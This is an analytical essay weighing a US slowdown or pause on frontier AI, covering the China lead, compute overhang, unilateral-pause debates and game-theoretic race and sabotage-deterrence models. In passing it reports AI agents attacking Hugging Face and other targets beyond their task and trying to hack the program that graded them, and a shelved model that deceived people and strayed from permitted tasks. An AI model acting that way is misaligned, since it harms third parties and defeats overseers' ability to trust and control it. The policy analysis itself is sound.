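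The other argument is that slower progress would give voters and legislators a chance to decide how to use AI before companies decided for them. The 2023 signatories had made the same point when they objected to leaving such choices to unelected technology executives. Amodei wrote in June that Congress could take several years to act, and that even the early steps governments were taking were at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic found that the length of the tasks its models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it becomes 64 times as long in two years. If legislators took two years over a law written for models that could do a day's work alone, models could do more than two months' work by the time it took effect.

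### What the public says

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of respondents preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

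The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 when developers should build superhuman AI. Some 64% said developers should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and the 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI if it met those conditions with people who would not accept it at all. Still, the preference for caution is too large for the wording to explain fully.

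It is less clear how many people would still want to slow down if they thought China would take the lead, because none of these questions included that trade-off.

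## The arguments against pausing, and the replies

American politicians who oppose a pause usually mention China first. Vice-President JD Vance did so in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked whether the government could pause AI that was getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

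Others were less hesitant after Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the next day that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create but that the United States had to stay ahead, Qi wrote. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

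Trump also thinks the danger is imaginary. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that he called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. If he is right, a pause would have no benefit, and giving up even one month of the lead would be a mistake. The argument about China is more interesting when made by people who take the danger seriously.

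In January 2026, Amodei wrote in an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology" that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for building powerful AI was so simple that somebody would always use it, and that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade or force them to stop. In September he called for a slowdown anyway. He still worried about China, which he told CBS News was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, but he now wanted democratic governments to try making Beijing an offer. Nobody had made one when he predicted in January how Beijing would respond.

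### How much of the lead a pause would use up

The cost of a pause depends on three numbers. Let L be the American lead in months, P the length of the pause in months, and r the speed of Chinese progress during the pause as a fraction of its usual speed. Then

lead after the pause = L − r × P

An eight-month lead shrinks to two months after a six-month pause if China continues at its usual speed (r = 1), and to five months if China slows to half speed (r = ½). The United States loses its lead if the pause lasts longer than L ÷ r, which is eight months in the first case and 16 in the second. Estimates of the present lead run from about four to eight months, so the table includes both figures. A negative number means the United States would be behind.

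| Lead before, and length of pause | r = 1 | r = ¾ | r = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months, paused for 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 8 months, paused for 12 | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 months, paused for 6 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 months, paused for 12 | −8 | −5 | −2 |

People who favour a pause tend to think that r is low. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, argues that Chinese companies advance mainly at the pace of the American models they copy and own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, so "if we slow down, they are likely to slow down" (Hyams, 2026, *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*). He sits on the board of a political campaign group that supports limits on AI. The 5% figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but these companies do depend on American models.

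It would probably affect China too late to save a short lead, though, because Chinese companies could keep copying existing American models until they drew level. Suppose they took eight months to draw level at their usual speed, then fell to half speed. After a twelve-month pause, they would be two months ahead. They would be four months ahead if they had never slowed down, but the United States would still lead by two months if they had fallen to half speed on the first day.

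American decisions would affect r as well. It would fall if the new controls on rented chips held, and rise if Nvidia got permission to sell China the chips that paused American companies no longer wanted. American companies would also keep giving their rivals something to copy if they stopped training but went on releasing stronger models they had already finished, or if they failed to protect their model weights from theft. If Chinese companies learned to automate their own research during the pause, r could exceed 1. At a third above its usual speed, China would close an eight-month gap in six months.

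Beijing might also choose to slow down. Hyams notes that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September that AI threatened Communist Party rule and called for more control over the technology. But tighter control of what chatbots tell the public would not restrain AI development, and Chinese officials have not offered to limit training.

Nobody has measured r, and the cautious assumption for a pause shorter than the lead is that it is close to 1. A six-month pause by the United States alone would then leave it somewhere between two months ahead and two months behind. The officials are right that this is a high price. They are wrong to treat every slowdown as equally expensive. If American companies keep working at a fraction s of their usual speed, the formula becomes

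lead after the slowdown = L − (r − s) × P

If the United States developed AI at two-thirds speed for a year while China continued as before, an eight-month American lead would shrink to four months. If export controls held China to three-quarters of its usual speed, the lead would shrink only to seven months. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. By this formula, the United States keeps its full lead only if China slows down at least as much as it does, which explains why he includes tighter export controls in the same plan.

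Elliot Leavy, writing for the British website UnHerd, argues that Amodei's plan would lose the race in another way. He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that the plan's inspections and pre-release tests would hinder both. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that China already leads in open-weight models and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. The objection is strong against any rule that requires companies to be able to recall a model, since nobody can recall published weights. It is weaker against a limit on frontier training, because much of Qwen's popularity comes from versions small enough for a home computer, and American companies could publish as many of those as they liked during a pause.

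The officials also don't say what the lead is for. Keeping all of it protects the country against a rival, which matters a good deal in hacking, but doesn't make American AI safer. If the most powerful models are dangerous whoever builds them, hurrying to build them first could cause a catastrophe that China had no part in. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attacks in July, is one of the leaders of the race. A government that took both dangers seriously would want to use some of its lead to work on safety, and the debate would then be about how much to use and when.

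### What actual delays have cost

American developers have held models back several times, so there is some evidence of what a delay does. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

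OpenAI did lose some ground. In October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6.1 was meant to succeed, on the Artificial Analysis index. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and soon returned to near the top of the index. Anthropic and Google had kept releasing models in the meantime, so the United States never lost first place.

The government itself caused an earlier delay in June 2026, when the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their safeguards against hacking, Garekar reports. No Chinese company overtook Anthropic in that time, and the best Chinese model of the following month was still more than four months behind on Epoch AI's index. But two weeks is too short to tell us much, because estimates of the lead differ by months.

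A company that delays a release may lose customers for years and still be able to build frontier models. Anthropic finished its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and has dominated the consumer market ever since, but by late 2026 Anthropic had the highest-ranked model in the world.

In these cases the developer delayed a release. OpenAI's halt to its own training in July was closer to a true pause, but the other American companies kept going, and Chinese companies could copy their releases. None of these cases reveals r, which could be observed only if all the leading American companies stopped for months. The delays do show that a company can withhold a model for a month or two and recover quickly, and that holding back a single model doesn't give China the lead.

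### Chips and ideas would pile up

Some people who worry about AI safety oppose a pause because they fear that AI capabilities would jump when it ended. Chip factories would keep producing chips during the pause and researchers would keep having ideas, so the first models trained afterwards could be far more capable than the last ones trained before it. Researchers call the unused computing power that builds up a compute overhang. In February 2023, Sam Altman used the idea as a reason to develop AGI sooner. He wrote that with less of an overhang, AI would improve more gradually and people would have more time to adapt.

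The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI has estimated that better methods make each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 15-fold a year. If both continued unseen during a pause, the first training run after a six-month pause could use about four times as much effective compute as the last one before it. The increase could be about 15-fold after a one-year pause and 225-fold after two years. Developers would skip the models in between, which might have revealed a problem while it was still small.

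These are upper limits. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and would use many of those they did buy to serve customers. Researchers test ideas by training models, so they would also find fewer improvements, especially if the pause covered large experiments as well as final training runs.

Governments could also control how the pause ended. A government able to stop companies from training larger models should be able to let them restart in steps, for example by allowing the largest training run to double in size every three months. Companies that had built up five times as much computing power would then need about seven months to use all of it, and evaluators could test each generation of models along the way. This works only if the government keeps to the schedule, and with China close behind, it would be under great pressure to let companies use all their computing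 power at once.

Opponents of pausing can argue that an overhang of chips would make AI progress jump afterwards, or that the United States would struggle to catch up with China. The more likely the first is, the less likely the second becomes, because American companies would restart with large stocks of new chips and China would have accumulated far fewer. The American companies would then advance quickly and could win back the ground they had lost.

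### The careful would stop and the careless would not

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in the autumn of 2026 that a pause that relies on conscience will mostly stop people who have one. He was criticizing a strategy he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want companies that take the danger seriously to stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees to resign, and countries to restrict AI even if China keeps racing.

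According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts it will happen, so he wants a fallback, which he calls Plan C. Under this plan, the companies most concerned about safety would stay ahead, build the dangerous model first, and use their lead to make it safe before someone less careful caught up. If those companies had already stopped, or lost their most careful staff, nobody could carry out the plan.

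Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, adds that safety takes money and time, so only a company with a lead and some market power can do much safety work. If the leaders paused, he writes in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent. As a hypothetical example, a company three months ahead of a reckless rival can do three months of extra testing before the rival catches up. If it uses that time this year on a model that turns out to be harmless, it will have no lead left for testing a dangerous model next year.

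Plan C is weak because it relies on the company to stop racing at the right moment. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that Plan C and openly nationalist calls to win the race "amount to basically the exact same thing" in practice (Vitalik, 2026, *Contra Scott on SURA*). In both, people who trust their own intentions accelerate now and promise to do good with the advantage later. A company can't know which month is the last safe one, and it will be under pressure from investors, customers and a close rival to delay stopping. By helping to speed up the race, it also gives everyone less time to prepare.

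Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, gives a more practical reply. Alexander attacks a version of the unilateral pause in which a company permanently shuts down its research and dismisses its staff. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better version, in which a frontier company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, on terms it defines itself, and moves the people concerned to alignment research and to products based on existing models. If other companies don't follow, it starts training again. A two-month trial would set the company back by roughly two months at most, and it would keep its staff, chips and customers.

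That answers much of Alexander's objection, as long as the company is ready to resume, but not all of it, because the closest American rivals may be only weeks apart and two months would be enough to lose first place. Mowshowitz thinks reasonable versions of stopping and speaking out would probably help even Plan C, but he grants that extreme versions could harm it.

The two camps are closer than their argument suggests. According to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander's first choice is a pause that every government joins, and his second is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. He and his critics disagree about what a careful company should do if neither pause happens.

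### Lives, growth and the value of extra time

If AI is going to cure diseases, people will die during any delay who would otherwise have lived. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument most aggressively in a 2023 manifesto, quoted by Hyams, where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths a form of murder. Amodei is also drawn to this argument. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

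A pause could lead to many deaths by delaying the benefits of advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and a six-month pause delayed all of its benefits by six months, 15 million more people would die. This scenario is extreme, since researchers could keep using existing models and new medicines would still need trials.

People who favour a pause would compare those deaths with the risk that AI kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, 15 million deaths are equivalent to a 0.19% chance of everyone dying. So even on these assumptions, a pause saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.19 percentage points. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts that chance above 10% within a decade, and by his estimate a pause would need to remove only about a fiftieth of the risk. Someone who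 thinks the chance is practically zero would conclude that a pause loses more lives than it saves. The same comparison applies to lost economic growth, because a country can recover lost income but can't recover from extinction.

The sum counts only the risk that a pause removes, so a pause that merely postponed the danger by six months would fail the test. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause letter for this reason. He writes that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and that a pause made little sense while models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the July incident. In that incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program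 that graded them. Researchers can now study that behaviour directly.

The change of mind is reasonable for laboratory research, but it underrates what governments could have done with the time in 2023. They could have trained evaluators, written laws and worked out how to track chips, all without a misbehaving model. Amodei himself now says that society needs more time for public debate about AI, which was just as true three years earlier.

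The same reasoning can support waiting longer. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so on that view a pause now would use up the lead too early. Amodei thinks a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within months. They disagree far more about when the danger will come than about saving time for when it is most useful.

### State power, and a pause that never ends

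A long pause would need more enforcement than a short one. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 400 in five. A government that wanted to keep everyone below today's frontier could start by monitoring a few huge data centres, but would eventually have to monitor university departments and medium-sized firms. Critics fear that it would need to monitor what people compute, and perhaps what they publish, and that officials would keep these powers after the danger had passed.

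This would probably happen more slowly than the numbers imply, because methods can't keep improving threefold a year forever and would improve more slowly if nobody could train large models. During a pause of six months or a year, inspectors would have to check only a handful of companies and sites, but the objection is serious for a ban meant to last decades.

The government can still intervene in AI without passing a new law. The US has no AI safety law, so the White House used export control law to ban Anthropic's two models in June. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). People who fear arbitrary power have more reason to worry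 about this arrangement than about a law that specifies the dangerous capabilities in advance and lets companies appeal to a court.

Others fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. A LessWrong forum contributor writing as wolajacy argues that AI has advanced so fast mainly because investors keep putting in more money. A pause would drive them away, and progress would then depend on the slow general improvement of chips (wolajacy, 2026, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*). If chip performance doubled every two years and spending stayed level, a tenfold increase in compute would take six to seven years, compared with about 17 months at the recent rate. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone now alive would die anyway.

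Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, finds this fear hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and she thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little (Grace, 2026, *Live disagreements with people around me*).

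Each of them has some historical support. Biologists halted some kinds of genetic engineering in 1974 and resumed under safety rules within about two years. The US government stopped funding certain experiments on dangerous viruses in 2014 and lifted the ban in 2017. By contrast, American utilities almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the late 1970s, and the country has built only a few from later orders, though high costs were as much a cause as safety rules. Coal and gas could replace nuclear power, whereas a government that gave up advanced AI would have to watch its rivals use it. Grace is therefore probably right about a pause with a fixed end. A pause that lasts until scientists reach a consensus could go on much longer, because a few determined sceptics might be enough to prevent that consensus.

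wolajacy's argument also conflicts with the fear of an overhang. If investors fled, nobody would buy the chips that were supposed to pile up. If they kept buying, AI development would have both the money and the machines to restart.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that favour established companies. Rules can do that. If proving that a model was safe cost, say, $50 million, OpenAI could easily afford it, but many startups couldn't. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told Qi that talk of runaway AI was a face-saving excuse for American companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

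Trump made nearly the opposite charge. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He and Sacks disagree about the effect on the companies, which depends on the kind of rule. A halt to training beyond the present frontier would hurt the leaders most, because everyone behind them could keep catching up. The formula for the national lead also applies to Anthropic's lead over a small American rival. Expensive licences would do more to protect established companies, especially if smaller models needed them too.

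The charge of capture is most convincing against the antitrust waiver that Amodei wants. Competitors allowed to meet and agree on how fast they improve their products might also agree on prices, or on standards that no open-weight developer could meet. Government mediation, which he proposes, would help, but officials would need enough technical knowledge to tell a safety standard from a barrier to entry.

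Sacks also told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, and Johnson said much the same. OpenAI has shown that a company can slow down alone, by pausing its training in July and shelving a model in September. But a company that does so may lose customers to one that doesn't, so most will slow down less than they think is safe. OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed, according to Stanciuc, but all of them kept scaling.

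Another problem with Johnson's position is that China would gain as much ground if every American company chose to slow down as it would if Congress ordered them to. Either he doesn't expect the companies to choose this, or his real objection is to the government forcing them.

Sacks also suspected that the companies want to slow down because they could face enormous lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may be right, but legislators make companies liable for harm partly so that they will be careful out of self-interest, and delaying a dangerous model has the same effect whatever the company's motive.

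## When each side would choose to slow down: models of the race

House Speaker Mike Johnson assumes that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. A simple two-player game shows why each country's choice to race or slow down depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think racing is.

### A game with two countries

In this model, the United States and China each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards the most powerful AI or to slow down. The winner of a race gets 10 points and the loser gets nothing. If both slow down, they share the benefits later and get 6 points each. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 5 points. If there is a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, each side loses 20 points. Only racing can cause a disaster, and two racers are more dangerous than one because neither has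 time to be careful.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% if one country races and 10% if both do. A country that races alone expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 points. The table gives a country's expected points for every combination of the two countries' choices, at these risks and at higher ones.

| The other country | This country | Risks of 5% and 10% | Risks of 20% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
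| slows down | slows down | 6 | 6 |
| slows down | races | 8.5 | 4 |
| races | slows down | −1 | −4 |
| races | races | 2.5 | −2.5 |

At the lower risks, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and expect 2.5 points each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. An agreement to slow down would need penalties, because each side would gain by breaking it.

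At the higher risk levels, a country still does better by racing if its rival races. But if the rival slows down, the country gets 6 points by slowing down too and only 4 by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each country mainly needs to be confident that the other will slow down.

The change from one game to the other comes where racing alone stops being worth more than slowing down together. If p is the risk of disaster when one country races, racing alone is worth

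10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

This falls below 6 when p is greater than 4/30, or about 13%.

Every number here is a guess, and changing the guesses moves the threshold a lot. If a disaster subtracts 100 points instead of 20, the threshold drops below 4%. If winning alone is worth 20, it rises to 35%. If slowing down together is worth 8, perhaps because the two countries trust each other to share the benefits, it falls to about 7%. The risks are guesses too, and each government acts on its own estimate, so Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, would race at any of these thresholds.

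A government above the threshold also has to judge how likely its rival is to slow down. With risks of 20% and 30%, slowing down is the better choice if that probability is at least 43%. With risks of 15% and 25%, only just above the threshold, the probability has to be at least 78%. So governments that are only moderately afraid of AI need much more trust, or much better verification, to slow down than governments that are very afraid.

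A government would slow down alone if it thought the risk from racing was high enough. For example, if one country racing creates a 20% risk of disaster and a second raises it above 36%, a country is better off staying out even if its rival races. Some supporters of unilateral pauses seem to believe the world is in this position.

Real governments can change course, which makes slowing down safer than it is in a model where each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. If American officials saw China speeding up, they could speed up too. That protection would fail if China could win before anyone noticed.

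### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful developers choose to be when any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

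A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is large, a weak team can seldom win by skipping precautions.

The model is easiest to solve when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

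s = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the risk is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

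| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut its precautions. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

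When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. This supports the argument that a larger lead gives the leader time for safety. But only the gap to the nearest rival counts, and chip controls on China don't widen the gaps between American companies. The controls may also raise enmity. Talk of Americans being "enslaved" to Chinese AI raises it too, and puts e close to 1.

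The percentages aren't forecasts. The model has no regulator, and the teams can't agree on a common safety level, which would require them to know something about each other. Knowledge can also make a race less intense if rivals discover that they are far apart. The result on knowledge is therefore a poor reason to oppose outside evaluators, though it is a reason to be careful about publishing exactly how close the leading companies are.

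*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can each use a risky technology at once or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. In the model, a small improvement in safety can increase the total risk, because it encourages states to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone.

The same thing can happen in the game with two countries. At risks of 15% and 25%, both countries can settle on slowing down, and there is no disaster. Suppose safety researchers then reduce the risks to 10% and 18%. Racing alone is now worth 7 points, more than the 6 for slowing down together, so both countries race. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 18%, and each country's expected score falls from 6 to 0.5. Governments that pay for safety research instead of agreeing to slow down could have this problem if the research makes racing only somewhat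 safer.

Stafford and colleagues also asked when the state that is behind would gamble on a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is much weaker, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and it is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. This complicates American policy, because a China that was hopelessly behind might give up the gamble, but one that is four to eight months behind in a hostile contest has more reason to take it.

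The leader could also offer the follower something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides would lose by leaving it. When the rewards for being first are high, though, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. The United States might, for example, offer China medical AI and safety methods in exchange for limits on training. It is now trying to deny China technology without offering anything in return.

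### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Many people who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, one that could overcome even nuclear deterrence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that this is true, and that governments understand the stakes and act rationally to protect themselves. They argue that under these assumptions, the race is too dangerous to enter.

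One danger is war. If Chinese leaders expected an American project to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a strong reason to attack it first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres that they hoped would not bring nuclear retaliation. China might not attack if its leaders didn't grasp the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that governments do. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but that is hardly possible when the data centres use as much electricity as a city. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then an American victory would be far from certain.

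The United States might also lose control of the system. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner too. Katzke and Futerman add that it would give a decisive advantage only if it improved so fast that rivals could not keep up, and that control is hardest when improvement is fast. If the United States did keep control, whoever commanded the system would have more power at home than a democracy could check.

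They conclude that the two countries are in an assurance game, in which both would prefer mutual restraint and each would race only if it expected the other to. Two later papers take a similar view. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

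The argument is a good reply to Aschenbrenner. It is weaker against the White House, which talks mostly about markets and standards. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that the United States could seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

But the belief that makes the race more dangerous also raises the value of winning. In the two-country game, doubling that value raises the threshold from 13% to 35%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they can't show that the total risk exceeds the higher threshold. The risk of war would have to make up much of the difference.

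The same belief makes losing worse. Suppose the loser gets −15 points, nearly as bad as a disaster, instead of 0. At risks of 20% and 30%, both countries still prefer to slow down together, but each now has to be about 80% sure that the other will do so, up from 43%. Fear of a Chinese victory therefore makes a country much less willing to take a chance on an agreement, even though it would still prefer one.

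Katzke and Futerman's argument has two further weaknesses. It treats each country as a single rational actor, but the ruler makes the decision, and an extreme concentration of power would harm citizens more than the ruler who gained it. Beijing also seems less convinced than Washington that superintelligence will settle the contest, which lowers the risk of a Chinese attack but weakens the reason for the US to race.

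### Deterrence by sabotage

If each country would attack a rival that was about to win the race, the threat alone might stop both from trying to win. This is the main idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

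A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would first spy on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training run, openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Each government, knowing the other could do this, would see little point in trying to get far ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought this threat already existed and that governments should make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

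The threat of sabotage could deter a country from racing even if the sabotage might fail. At the lower risks in the game, racing alone is worth 8.5 points and slowing down together is worth 6. If the rival had a 30% chance of wrecking the project in time and leaving the racer with nothing, the value of racing alone would fall to about 5.95. A country that expected its rival to slow down would then prefer to slow down too.

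But the threat has to be believable. The Soviet Union could see a missile launch and knew what it meant, whereas no single event marks the start of a bid for AI dominance. By one reading, American companies make one every few months. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself might do most of the work inside existing data centres, where a foreign intelligence service could easily miss it. In 2025, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded to the proposal by describing changes it would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence.

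Sabotage would also only delay American AI development. A company that keeps copies of its models can restart on other chips, and American companies have many large data centres. China would have to attack repeatedly, or attack so many sites at once that it would start a war. If the US government doubted that China would risk nuclear retaliation to stop an AI project, the threat of bombing would not deter the US, and China would be left with cyberattacks, whose effect is uncertain.

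The threat of sabotage might also make war more likely. An attack is most likely to succeed before the project is finished and its defences are ready, so a government that distrusts its own intelligence has a reason to strike early. Expecting sabotage also gives governments a reason to hide their projects, which makes their rivals more suspicious.

Policy advocates have already made the idea more one-sided. CAIS AF, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, based its advice for Trump's AI Action Plan on *Superintelligence Strategy*. The group told the administration to improve its intelligence on foreign AI projects, develop offensive cyber weapons to deter rivals, tighten chip controls and keep America's "edge in the AI race". It didn't suggest that the United States should be deterred as well. Chinese officials could reasonably see these recommendations as a bid for dominance, which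 the strategy was supposed to prevent.

Sabotage would work better as a fallback than as the basis for policy. The possibility of it may make both governments a little more cautious, and each might prefer an agreed slowdown to living with the threat.

### Should a careful company stop first?

The same questions arise among companies, which also have close rivals. Scott Alexander and Geoffrey Irving, who argued about unilateral pauses in the autumn of 2026, both favour a pause that everyone joins. Alexander had earlier complained about people confusing unilateral pauses with joint ones in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter keeps explaining that both countries would slow down while an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead.

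They disagree about whether a careful company should stop before anyone else does. In "Against SURA", Alexander argued that the steps that most help a global pause can hurt Plan C, his fallback. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks a global pause benefits from public alarm, informed politicians and better verification technology, while the fallback depends on companies being full of people who care about alignment.

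Alexander later defended his opposition to stopping alone with analogies, which Pace quotes. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender. Pace answers with a story in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

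The analogies differ in where the danger comes from. A country that keeps its nuclear weapons mainly fears its enemy's weapons, and its own help deter an attack. A company that builds a misaligned superintelligence creates the danger itself, and building it first doesn't protect the company. Pace's story fits this better. Alexander's better reflects the fact that stopping one company doesn't stop the others, and no government has yet offered to stop them all.

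Vitalik Buterin objects to the fallback on moral grounds, drawing on an older essay in which Alexander praised "asymmetric" weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. Racing works equally well for anyone who feels sure of being the good side. The objection also has a practical side. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if every team thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster, enmity is close to its maximum and every team cuts safety to win.

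Irving defends only a limited or conditional pause, which ends if nobody follows. The company could, for example, stop all large training runs but allow small experiments, and tighten the terms later with anyone who joins.

Irving also disputes the idea that companies would be more willing to promise a pause on condition that others pause than to pause unconditionally. He argues that a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. This is a good point about starting a pause, and his own plan avoids the problem of every company waiting for another to begin. But the same difficulty returns at the end of his plan, when the company has to decide whether a rival that has cut its training by half, or only said so, has followed its lead.

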